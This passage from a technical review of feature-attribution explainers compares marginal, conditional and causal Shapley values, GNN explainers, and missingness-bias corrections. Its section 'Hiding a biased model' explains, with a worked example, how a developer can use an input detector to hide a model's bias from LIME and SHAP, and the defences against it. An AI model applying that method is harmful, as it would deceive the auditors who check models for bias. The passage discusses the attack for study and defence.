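Frye and colleagues also consider models that always agree in practice. When x₂ is a copy of x₁, as in the earlier example, the models f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) never differ on real data, because the bracket is always zero. Marginal sampling gives f the scores x₁ and 0, and gives g the scores 101x₁ and −100x₁. Conditional sampling gives x₁/2 and x₁/2 for both. A defender of marginal sampling can answer that the scores for g are correct, since changing x₂ alone would change g's output by 100 times as much. That information is useful to an engineer worried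 about a data error in one column, but not to an applicant whose two columns always match.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose that users choose marginal scores if they want to know about the particular model and conditional scores if they want to know about the relationships in the data.

For the first case, they used loans from the lending website LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of the top features to their means, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen, as they more or less acknowledge. They measured risk in log odds, in which logistic regression is linear, so a marginal score is exactly the change from setting a feature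 to its mean.

The second case is from biology, where a researcher is interested in genes rather than any one model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional scores spread the credit over the whole group and so recovered more of the 40 genes. But marginal scores also reflected the correlations better when they fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explainer.

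Chen, Janizek and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model and got a score of zero under marginal sampling, but conditional sampling gave it credit because it correlates with the model's inputs. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded characteristic such as race, though they add that simply checking correlations could do the same.

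The compromise is sensible, and they conclude that most uses of explanations call for being true to the model. It does less to answer the complaint about impossible inputs, because all the models in these experiments are linear, and a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. A neural network can behave differently on impossible inputs than on realistic ones, so a user who wants scores that are true to it still has to decide whether the explanation should cover its outputs for impossible applicants.

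Some researchers reject this compromise. Covert and colleagues argue that, once we assume a distribution for the data, only conditional sampling is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider both versions inadequate. They argue that Shapley values have mathematical properties people wouldn't expect of an explanation and don't match what people want explanations for. They would restrict Shapley values to narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues interpret this argument as treating the split between the two versions as a fatal flaw, and reply that each version has a proper use.

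*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Bucur and colleagues, 2020) proposes a third version. It still uses interventions, but on the world instead of the input fields, so raising someone's income can also change her debts. In the copied-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the scores are x₁ and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, setting either one fixes the output, and the scores are x₁/2 each. This gives a principled reason to credit some unused features and not others, but the user has to know what causes what, and she often doesn't.

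The labels in this debate can be confusing because papers assign them differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares the two versions on four prediction tasks from US census data, lists Aas and colleagues as interventional and Sundararajan and Najmi as observational. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reverse these labels, and their assignment fits what each group argues.

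### Hiding a biased model

Impossible inputs can also let a dishonest developer hide a model's bias from an explainer. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to do this with a biased model, a harmless model and a detector that tells real cases from perturbed ones. The detector sends real cases to the biased model and inputs that look perturbed to the harmless one. The bias therefore affects real decisions, but the explainer mostly measures the harmless model. One of their tests used COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records.

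A small calculation shows how well this can work. Suppose a model has ten features and scores applicants by race alone, giving 20 points to half of them and 70 to the other half. The average is 45, so an honest explanation for someone in the first group gives race −25 and everything else 0. Now add a perfect detector and a harmless model that gives everyone 70:

1. With no features kept, marginal sampling enters whole real applicants, so v(S) is 45.
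2. With some features kept and others replaced, the detector spots the splice, and v(S) is 70.
3. With all ten kept, the applicant is real again, and v(S) is 20.

In each order, the first feature added gains 25 and the last loses 50. Each of the ten is first in a tenth of the orders and last in a tenth, so each scores 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. Race gets a tenth of its true score, the same score as the nine features that neither model uses. If the harmless model relied on some innocent feature, that feature would rank highest.

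Frye and colleagues got a similar result without a detector. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex field. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, combined over the whole dataset, was zero, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero is accurate in the sense that the new network had learned to do without the field, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as a sign that the predictions had changed.

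Conditional sampling is the most direct answer to Slack and colleagues, because realistic replacements never trigger the harmless model. Lin and colleagues later showed that if two models differ by at most some amount on realistic inputs, v(S) under conditional sampling differs by at most the same amount for every coalition. For marginal sampling and fixed replacements, the limit is the largest difference on any input, realistic or not, which a dishonest developer can make as large as he likes. The guarantee for conditional sampling assumes exact conditional draws, and Lin and colleagues describe the usual estimates as error-prone. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent defence aimed at the same attack.

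### How much the scores differ in practice

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, tested zero, median, uniform, marginal and conditional replacements on the same models. Their main example is a random forest, an average of many decision trees, that predicts house prices in King County, Washington. They trained it on sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and explained its predictions for December 2023. Its median error was about 11% of the price.

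Raw scores differ between replacement rules partly because the rules have different zero points. Xu and colleagues therefore took 500 pairs of homes and divided the difference in their floor-area scores by the difference in their floor areas, which gives a price per square foot. For a linear model, this price would equal the weight on floor area under zero, median or marginal replacement, so any difference between those rules comes from the forest's non-linearity.

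| Replacement | Average per square foot | Time for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $95 | 0.08 s |
| Median | $149 | not reported |
| Uniform | $170 | 0.21 s |
| Marginal, 100 sampled homes | $172 | 1.83 s |
| Marginal, 10 typical homes | $260 | 2.74 s |
| Conditional | $234 | 1.71 s |

The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest. For one home of 1,360 square feet, floor area lowered the predicted price by $97,000 under marginal sampling and by $316,000 under conditional sampling. The ranking of features changes too. Marginal sampling with 100 homes gives a lot of weight to the building's grade, while conditional sampling gives more weight to floor area. Xu and colleagues found similar variation in models of polymers and HIV drugs.

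The two marginal rows are the most surprising, because they follow the same principle but are $88 apart. They differ only in their reference homes. One uses 100 homes from the training data, and the other uses 10 that a clustering algorithm made to summarise that data. The gap between 100-home marginal sampling and conditional sampling is smaller, at $62, so the choice of reference homes can change the answer more than the choice between marginal and conditional scores.

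Some of these figures need careful reading. Xu and colleagues call the second baseline a mean in their results and a median in their methods. Their uniform version used 100 training homes, so its draws may not have covered each feature's range evenly, which would explain why its result is so close to that of marginal sampling. The conditional version used different software and only 100 combinations of features, so its running time isn't comparable with the others. The price per square foot also varies widely from pair to pair, with standard deviations between $214 and $270. Nobody knows the forest's true price per square foot, so the comparison can show that the rules disagree but not which is right.

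Xu and colleagues did the work at the property company Zillow and use it to promote their own method, which replaces removed features with those of one similar home. This fixed replacement gives $189 per square foot in 0.08 seconds. Their best argument for it is that fixed replacements are easy to understand, because a seller can see which home the explanation compares hers with.

### Random features on a connected node

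On a graph, an explainer can give a removed node random features and leave its edges in place. On Cora, a cited paper would receive words drawn from other papers, and the result depends heavily on how they are drawn. Copying the whole word list from one paper gives a real abstract, while drawing each word separately mixes the vocabulary of many papers. Uniform noise would include about 717 of the 1,433 words, compared with about 19 in an abstract at the 1.3% rate that Duval and Malliaros use.

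The earlier node averages the messages 2, 4 and 9 from its three neighbours. If random features make the third message 0 or 10 with equal probability, the average is 2 in half the draws and 5.33 in the other half. The third neighbour has a weight of one third in every draw, so the explainer changes its message without removing it from the average. Under attention aggregation, each draw also changes the weights of the other two neighbours.

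Replacing a neighbour's features with a random draw may be as implausible as splicing together an applicant from different people's records. Papers mostly cite work on related topics, so a paper on genetic algorithms that cites one on probability theory is unusual, and the words in the randomly drawn paper are evidence for the wrong class. Averaging over many draws balances the classes but doesn't make any single graph more realistic. Conditional sampling would have to draw a node's features given its neighbours' features and the pattern of edges, and that distribution is harder to estimate than any in a table of applicants.

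A node with randomly drawn features still relays messages, however many draws the explainer makes. In a two-layer network, it receives messages from its neighbours in the first layer and passes them on in the second. Random draws from the data also fail on BA-Shapes, just as the mean does, because all the nodes there have identical features.

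## The case for disconnecting the node

A node whose features are replaced with means or random values still relays messages and counts as a neighbour. Disconnecting the node stops both. A GNN applies the same steps at every node however many edges the graph has, so an explainer can delete a node's edges and run the model on what remains. It can therefore remove a citation without choosing a replacement value, which it would need for the income field on a loan application.

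In *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs*, Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues (2022) use this argument to avoid replacement values. They explain classifiers of brain networks, in which each node is a brain region and each edge joins two regions that interact strongly. These classifiers need the same regions in every network but accept any set of edges, so the explainer changes only the edges.

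Disconnecting a node takes one model run per coalition and creates no atoms that are half carbon. It also has a natural meaning on a citation network, because it shows how the GNN would classify a paper if one of its citations were missing. Cora has 2,708 papers and 5,429 citations, or about four neighbours per paper, and a paper with three is not unusual.

BA-Shapes shows the advantage most clearly. Replacing features with their mean gives every node a score of zero there, but GraphSVX, which disconnects nodes instead, identified the house-shaped groups with an accuracy of 0.99. That accuracy fell to 0.80 when Duval and Malliaros sampled nearly every coalition, which should bring the scores closer to the exact Shapley values. Disconnecting nodes can therefore find structure that the mean misses, but a high accuracy on this benchmark doesn't mean that the scores are good estimates of Shapley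 values.

In another test, Duval and Malliaros added 541 random papers to Cora, retrained a GAT and checked whether explanations included the added papers. GraphSVX's explanations included almost none, and those from GNNExplainer, which weakens edges, included nearly as few. In their appendix, Duval and Malliaros compare ways of sampling coalitions, but they don't compare isolating a node with replacing its features.

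### The rule on a small graph

Suppose paper v, whose classification we want to explain, has two neighbours, a and b, and a has one other neighbour, c. An adjacency matrix A records this with a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge. GraphSVX computes a new matrix

A′ = (M A M) ⊙ I(A)

M is a square matrix with the node mask on its diagonal, 1 for each node to keep and 0 for each node to remove. I(A) stands for a repair that matters only when a kept node loses its route to v. To remove a, the rule multiplies by M on the left, which sets a's row to 0, and on the right, which sets a's column to 0. Without the repair, the result is:

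| | v | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 → 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once node a is isolated, node v receives nothing from it. Node v still receives b's message and, in a GCN, its own, because a GCN adds an edge from every node to itself. If a node's effect consists of its messages, Duval and Malliaros are right that isolation "totally removes" it.

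Disconnecting a node does not fully remove it when a GNN classifies a whole graph, such as a molecule, although they say exactly the same principle applies there. A molecule classifier combines the final representations of all the atoms, a step called pooling, and the rule changes only edges. An isolated atom keeps its features and its edge to itself, so the classifier still includes it in the pooling.

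Isolating an atom can strengthen its signal. A GCN weights a nitrogen atom's own message by ¼ when the atom has three neighbours, and by 1 when it is isolated. Duval and Malliaros' molecule classifier uses max pooling, which takes the largest value of each entry across all atoms. If one entry signals nitrogen, isolating the nitrogen atom may raise that entry's pooled value. To remove the atom completely, the explainer also has to leave it out of the pooling.

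### A hidden replacement

Isolating a neighbour in effect replaces its message with a value determined by the aggregation step. The node in the earlier example averages the messages 2, 4 and 9. Isolating the neighbour that sent the 9 lowers the average from 5 to 3. Keeping that neighbour but changing its message to 3, the average of the other two, gives the same result ((2 + 4 + 3)/3 = 3).

Under mean aggregation, disconnecting a neighbour has the same effect on the receiving node as replacing that neighbour's message with the average of the other neighbours' messages. Under attention aggregation, the equivalent replacement is a weighted average of those messages. Under sum aggregation, it is 0.

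Isolating a neighbour therefore also introduces a bias towards an average, taken over the node's other neighbours instead of the dataset. If a paper has five neighbours that all send the same message, isolating one of them leaves the average unchanged. Shapley values reduce this bias, because the first of the five to join the coalition can still change the output.

Degree-normalised aggregation is less tidy. The small graph gives these weights in a GCN, counting each node's edge to itself in its degree:

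| Message to v | Weight in the original graph | Weight after isolating a |
|---|---|---|
| from v itself | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| from a | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | none |
| from b | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Removing a increases the weight of v's own words by 50% and the strength of b's message by about 22%. The score for a combines these changes with the loss of a's message.

A defender of isolation can reply that counting as a neighbour is part of a node's effect, which replacing features leaves in place. Except for I(A), the GNN would compute exactly these weights if a were not in the graph. Isolation is therefore a good way to find out what would happen if v had no link to a. Measuring what the text of a contributed requires the other weights to stay fixed. Message suppression comes closer to this because it sets the message on an edge to zero but still counts the edge in degrees and attention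 weights.

Isolating a node can also affect nodes that its messages don't reach, because it changes its neighbors' degrees. In a one-layer GCN, v receives no message from c, but isolating c lowers a's degree from 3 to 2, which raises the weight of a's message to v from 0.33 to 0.41. As a result, c can still get a nonzero score.

For a GNN with k layers, Duval and Malliaros discard nodes more than k edges from v, on the grounds that they can't influence the prediction. When they restored the discarded nodes, those nodes accounted for an average of 8% of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. They don't explain why the figure isn't zero. Sampling error and changes in degree could each produce some of it. The same effect would be a problem for the exact method of Muschalik and colleagues, which relies on distant nodes having no influence.

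### Lost routes and GraphSVX's repair

Isolating a also cuts off c, whose only route to v runs through a. If a coalition keeps c but not a, the output is the same as if it kept neither. Duval and Malliaros consider that this understates the influence of distant nodes, so GraphSVX repairs the graph before running the model:

1. Check each kept node within k edges of v for a route to v.
2. If it has none, use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest routes in the original graph, and pick one of them at random.
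3. Put the edges of that route back.
4. Overwrite the features of the nodes along the route, so that they pass messages on without adding their own content.

The fourth step replaces the features of every node on a restored route, which again requires choosing what to put in place of a removed input. Duval and Malliaros's main text gives these nodes mean values, obtained by sampling, but Algorithm 2 in their appendix gives them the features of v.

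On a dataset like Cora, giving a node mean features is very different from giving it v's features. A node with mean features is close to an empty abstract, whereas a node with v's features is a second copy of the paper being explained. The copy's messages add evidence for whatever class v's words indicate, so node c would get credit for v's words. GraphSVX's code is public, so users can check which replacement it makes before interpreting the scores of distant nodes.

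The repair raised accuracy by an average of 19% on two synthetic datasets, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, in which small cycles or grids hang from a tree. It made no difference on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, where most of the nodes that an explainer should find are direct neighbours of v. The gain doesn't show which replacement is better. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the two tree datasets, describes Tree-Cycles as having no node features and builds Tree-Grid in the same way. If all nodes have the same features, the mean is identical to v's features.

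On such graphs the fourth step also does nothing, because the removed node already has the features that overwrite it. Restoring a route then brings the node back in full. Suppose, leaving b aside, that the output is 0 for v alone, 4 with a, and 10 with both a and c:

| Nodes kept | Output without the repair | Output with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 4 | 4 |
| c only | 0 | 10 |
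| both | 10 | 10 |

Without the repair, the Shapley values are

φ_a = ½(4 − 0) + ½(10 − 0) = 7 and φ_c = ½(0 − 0) + ½(10 − 4) = 3

With it, they are

φ_a = ½(4 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 2 and φ_c = ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 4) = 8

Node c now scores four times as much as a, although c can affect v only through a. This may partly explain the 19% gain. The nodes of a cycle or grid can be several edges from v, so a rule that gives distant nodes higher scores will find more of them.

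*GNNShap* (Akkas, 2024) takes the opposite approach and does not restore lost routes. It scores edges instead of nodes. In a two-layer GNN, an edge two steps from v contributes nothing unless the coalition also keeps an edge that carries its message to v, and Akkas thinks the scores should reflect this. Leaving the routes out also saves time, because every coalition with no edges into v gives the same output as v alone. GNNShap can skip the model run for these coalitions, which reduces the number of runs by 20%.

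Leaving the routes lost fits the Shapley value better than repairing them. An employee whose work reaches customers only through a colleague earns the company nothing on days when the colleague is away, and the Shapley value already accounts for this by averaging over all orders of arrival. Repairing the routes makes more sense for someone who wants to know what information c holds, regardless of how it reaches v.

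### Graphs unlike any in training

Disconnecting one atom can leave a graph that isn't a molecule, whereas a citation network that loses one citation is still an ordinary citation network. Isolating a carbon atom in benzene breaks the ring into a chain of five carbons and leaves the isolated carbon's hydrogen attached to nothing. Coalitions that keep half the atoms can consist mostly of fragments, and Muschalik and colleagues say GNNs perform poorly on such graphs.

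SubgraphX, the explainer from Yuan, Yu and colleagues' *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), looks for the connected group of nodes with the highest Shapley value, treating the group as a single player. To compute v(S), it sets the features of removed nodes to zero but leaves their edges in place, out of a similar worry that graphs are "very sensitive to structural changes". Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work for this claim and don't test it themselves.

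SubgraphX cuts edges when it searches for candidate groups. It starts from the whole graph and deletes one node at a time, along with all its edges. If the graph splits, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. These deletions determine which groups it considers, but the GNN never runs on the pruned graphs.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler version of SubgraphX that does run the GNN on each pruned graph and uses the output as the group's score. SubgraphX beat it and two other explainers in five of six experiments, judged by how much the prediction changed after removing the nodes each method selected. Either structural removal or the lack of Shapley values could explain why the simpler version did worse, so the result isn't clear evidence against structural removal.

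In Yuan and colleagues' version of BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph, every node's features are all 1. Replacing them with 0 changes the node's messages, so SubgraphX can find the houses without cutting an edge. But no node in the training data has features of 0, so zeroing avoids an unfamiliar structure but introduces unfamiliar features.

### Weakening edges instead of cutting them

A graph with 50 edges has more than a quadrillion subsets of edges, and GNNExplainer avoids searching them by letting edges be partly present. It gives the GNN the matrix

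A ⊙ σ(M)

where M here holds one adjustable number for each edge, and σ squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to keep the probability of the predicted class high. Penalties favour small masks and push the values towards 0 or 1. At the end, GNNExplainer drops the edges with low values and presents the remaining subgraph as the explanation.

The GNN was trained on edges that were either present or absent, so an edge at 0.3 of its strength is unlike anything it saw in training. Duval and Malliaros call this the "introduced evidence" problem, because a fractional mask can give the graph a new meaning. And since σ never reaches 0, GNNExplainer doesn't fully remove any edge until the final cut. Every edge in the neighbourhood is still partly present during optimisation, so the GNN's output then may differ from its output for the explanation shown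 to the user.

Ying and colleagues justify the fractions with an inequality that requires the GNN's uncertainty to be a convex function of the graph. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition, but report that minimising the objective often led to high-quality explanations.

GNNExplainer replaces a masked feature with a random draw from the data, because setting it to zero would miss features that matter to the prediction but have values near zero. Both GNNExplainer and GraphSVX weaken or cut edges but replace features.

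### When the missing edges matter

Cutting edges can only measure the importance of structure that is present in the graph. Perotti and colleagues ran into this problem with GRAPHSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to motifs, small connected patterns of edges that a user specifies in advance. A brain network may be classified as it is because it lacks a motif, but removing a missing motif changes nothing. A zero baseline has the same problem with an absent word, whose value is already zero.

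Perotti and colleagues therefore compared two ways of masking a motif. "Remove" deletes whichever of its edges are present, and "toggle" also adds those that are absent. The test used 500 synthetic graphs with 100 nodes each and six motifs of ten edges each. They added each motif to some of the graphs in one class and deleted it from some of those in the other, with a probability between 0 and 75% that varied by motif. A GNN learned to tell the classes apart with 79% accuracy.

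Scores from both methods rose with the scores that Perotti and colleagues expected, but toggling matched them better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But the comparison favours toggling by design, because the expected score is non-zero for nearly every motif that they deleted from a graph. A deleted motif has no edges left to remove, so "remove" gives it a score of zero unless it shares edges with another motif.

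Toggling can make a large change to the graph even when a motif's expected score is zero. The graphs contain a fifth of all possible edges, so a motif that nobody added or deleted has about two of its ten edges by chance. Toggling it leaves eight, which is nearly the complete motif. Toggling also fails Covert and colleagues' requirement that the original value make no difference after removal, because the toggled edge is always the opposite of the original.

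Perotti and colleagues used toggling to explain a classifier of brain scans from 871 people, 403 of whom had autism. The classifier was right 68.5% of the time. For one patient whom it classified as autistic, the explanation consisted almost entirely of a motif missing from the patient's network. Removing edges or isolating any of the motif's nodes would have given that motif little or no credit.

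## The case for preparing the model for missing inputs

Dataset means, random values and disconnected nodes can all give a trained model inputs unlike any in its training data. Some researchers conclude that no replacement is neutral for the model, because its training never covered missing inputs. They instead adapt the model or correct its output.

Suppose the bank had trained its model on files in which randomly chosen fields read "unknown". The model would have learned to score applicants from the remaining fields, and an explainer could remove an applicant's income by entering "unknown". Without that training, "unknown" would be another value unlike those in the training data.

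### Missingness bias and its measure

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave missingness bias its name. The usual measure compares how often a model predicts each class before and after an explainer removes, or ablates, random parts of the inputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, write it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

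bias = Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and q_k is the share of ablated inputs that it assigns to the same class. Suppose a model labels half of a set of intact brain scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 80% of the ablated scans "healthy". Its bias is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

Jain and colleagues plotted the entropy of the predicted classes, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread. If the classes are equally common on intact inputs, the KL divergence equals the entropy lost through ablation.

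The formula ignores whether each prediction is correct. A model that swapped every label after ablation would score zero, because the split would still be 50/50. A score above zero isn't always a fault either. Suppose half the scans contain a tumour, and ablation hides it in 60% of those scans. A radiologist who reported only what she could see would call 50% + 30% = 80% of all the scans healthy, so her bias would also be 0.193. Sridhar and colleagues found that their classifier still leaned towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. Hidden tumours therefore probably don't explain the whole shift, but the measure can't separate their effect from a fault in the model.

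### Blacked-out patches and dropped patches

Jain and colleagues compared two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-S, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and so needs a value for every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token that records its content and position. The tokens exchange information through attention, which works with any number of tokens, so an explainer can remove a patch by dropping its token, much as it can isolate a node in a graph attention network.

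The researchers blacked out patches for the ResNet and dropped them for the vision transformer. With half of each image removed, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The pattern of black squares seems to have acted as evidence for these classes. The vision transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

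The ResNet also changed its predictions quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its predictions had little to do with the original ones. Filling the patches with the dataset's mean colour or with random colours gave much the same results as black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but it doesn't fully remove the information in them, since a person can often still guess what a completely blurred photograph shows.

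This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also ran the vision transformer with blacked-out patches. It still showed much less bias than the ResNet, which means part of the advantage comes from the architecture. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further.

To see how the bias affects explanations, they ran LIME with eight replacement colours and checked how far the highest-scoring patches agreed for each pair of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The vision transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because dropping a patch involves no colour, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct.

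In a second, more informative test, the researchers removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how many predictions changed. For the ResNet, removing these patches changed predictions about as fast as removing random ones. For the vision transformer, predictions changed fastest when the patches came from LIME's explanation of that same network, rather than from explanations of an identical network trained from a different random starting point, explanations of the ResNet, or random choices.

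### Training on masked inputs

Convolutional networks can't drop patches, but they can be trained to handle blacked-out ones. Jain and colleagues retrained both the ResNet and the vision transformer on images with half the patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet kept its original predictions through the removal of many more patches, and LIME's explanations of it were now better than random ones. Retraining made little difference to the vision transformer.

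*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues for training text classifiers to handle missing inputs. Hase and colleagues hold that, for a single trained model, the cause of a change in output is clear, because the explainer replaced some words. They are therefore unconvinced by the common complaint that, when a model's confidence falls after a removal, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strange input caused the fall.

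Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But a model's output on an input unlike its training data depends heavily on things it didn't learn, such as the random weights it started with. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explainer removes the word by substituting a special mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output when the mask token is its only input. No training example contained that token, so different starting weights could give the same word a different score. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", because they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

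The researchers first tested how well ordinary models cope with missing words. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets: SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. Then they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five ways:

- substituting the mask token
- blocking attention to the word
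- deleting the word and closing the gap
- replacing the word's internal representation with zeros
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model considers plausible in the gap

The mask token and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. Averaging over plausible words, the text version of conditional sampling, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This counts against the claim that realistic replacements keep inputs familiar to the model only if lower accuracy is a sign of unfamiliar inputs. If a language model replaces "not" with "very" in "the film was not good", the new sentence is still ordinary. The prediction of the model being explained then counts as an error only because the sentence now means something else.

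Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which adds a copy of every training text that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words and has the same label. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the removal methods they tested. They left out averaging over plausible words because it required too much computation. On complete texts, accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. They claim only that what the model learned from data now has much more influence, not that the random starting weights no longer matter at all.

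Masked training might also help GNNs. A developer could train a GNN on fragments of molecules as well as whole molecules. The experiments by Jain, Hase and their colleagues cover images and text, so they don't show how well this would work.

### Correcting the output of a frozen model

Retraining a large model is expensive, and a customer who rents one over the internet usually can't do it. Sridhar and colleagues propose a much cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model's weights alone and changes only its output. A classifier first computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. MCal takes the list of logits z for an ablated input and replaces it with

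Wz + b

where W is a square matrix and b is a list of shifts, one for each class. For a classifier with four classes, such as one of the brain-scan models, W and b contain 20 numbers in total.

Suppose the model gives an ablated scan a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of showing a tumour. The vector b alone can lower the "healthy" logit by 1.25, which changes these to about 40% and 60%. W can also rescale the logits or mix them, so that evidence for one class affects another.

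Fitting MCal takes three steps:

1. Run the frozen model on intact inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Ablate random parts of the same inputs and record the model's logits.
3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected logits for each ablated input favour the class recorded for the intact one.

The loss in the third step is cross-entropy. If the recorded class is k and u = Wz + b, the loss for one input is

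ln(Σ_j exp(u_j)) − u_k

The first term is a convex function of u and the second is linear. The model is frozen, so z is fixed and u depends linearly on W and b. The loss is therefore convex in W and b, which means every local minimum is global and gradient descent can't settle in a poor one, as it might when retraining a whole network. When Sridhar and colleagues tested different training-set sizes, every run finished within five seconds.

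This guarantee applies to the cross-entropy loss, not to missingness bias, so the W and b with the lowest loss may not have the lowest bias. Gradient descent can't minimise the bias directly, because the bias depends only on which class has the highest logit and therefore changes in jumps.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

| Type of data | Datasets | Model | How they removed inputs |
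|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Brain MRI, CheXpert (chest X-rays), BreakHis (breast tissue) | ViT-B16, a vision transformer | black patches |
| Text | MedQA, MedMCQA (exam questions) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | the string UNKWORDS |
| Tables | PhysioNet, Breast Cancer, CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | XGBoost, a collection of decision trees | feature means |

For images they removed between 0/16 and 15/16 of the patches, in steps of 1/16. For text and tables they removed between 0% and 90% of the inputs, in steps of 10%. Since the bias varies with the share removed, they fitted a separate W and b for each step. They compared MCal with four kinds of alternative: a different replacement, retraining on inputs with half their parts removed at random, architectural support for missing inputs, and standard methods for correcting a model's confidence. On three of the eight datasets in *Missingness Bias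 Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, the confidence corrections lowered the bias by 3% at most. The other methods gave these biases:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Different replacement | Retraining | Architectural support | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.00067 | 0.140 | 0.00743 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.0267 | 0.150 | 0.00882 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.00568 | 0.213 | 0.0000192 |

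MCal reduced the bias by a factor of 16 on the brain scans, 19 on the chest X-rays and about 5,000 on the breast-cancer records. Retraining did even better on the brain scans. MCal has an advantage in this comparison because it uses a different correction for each share of the input removed, while retraining produces one model for all shares. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted a single W and b for all shares, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

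Changing the replacement gave inconsistent results. For images, replacing removed pixels with the dataset's average colour instead of black reduced the bias by over 40% on the chest X-rays but increased it by over a quarter on the brain scans. On the tabular data, the bias rose from 0.102 to 0.144. This isn't evidence for or against mean substitution, because the paper describes both the uncorrected model and the alternative as using feature means and doesn't explain why their biases differ.

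XGBoost is built to accept missing values, so Sridhar and colleagues left the removed fields empty instead of entering the mean. Surprisingly, this doubled the bias on the breast-cancer records and also increased it on CTG. At each split, XGBoost sends cases with a missing value down a default branch, which it chooses during training. If the training records have no gaps, there is no data on which to base that choice. This may explain the increased bias, although the researchers don't test it.

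The results for vision transformers are harder to explain. Sridhar and colleagues adapted the models to ignore removed patches, following Jain and colleagues, but this barely helped on the chest X-rays and made things worse on the brain scans. One possible reason is that an ImageNet photograph with half its patches missing often still shows its subject, whereas a scan may lose its only tumour. A model that ignores the missing patches and finds no tumour in the rest should predict "healthy", but this prediction counts as bias under the measure.

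The same problem affects how MCal learns. It is always trained to match the model's prediction for the complete scan, even when the ablated scan no longer shows the tumour. It can therefore restore the original share of tumour predictions without recovering the missing evidence, so restoring that share alone doesn't show that the model is using the visible patches sensibly. Sridhar and colleagues report better evidence, which is that MCal improved accuracy at every proportion of input removed. They also report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan model improved on a fidelity test.

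### Confidence on incomplete inputs

A model can keep predicting the right classes on ablated inputs and still be far too confident. This matters because many explainers measure changes in the predicted probability. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) studies whether these probabilities are calibrated. When a calibrated model predicts a class with 80% probability, it is right about 80% of the time.

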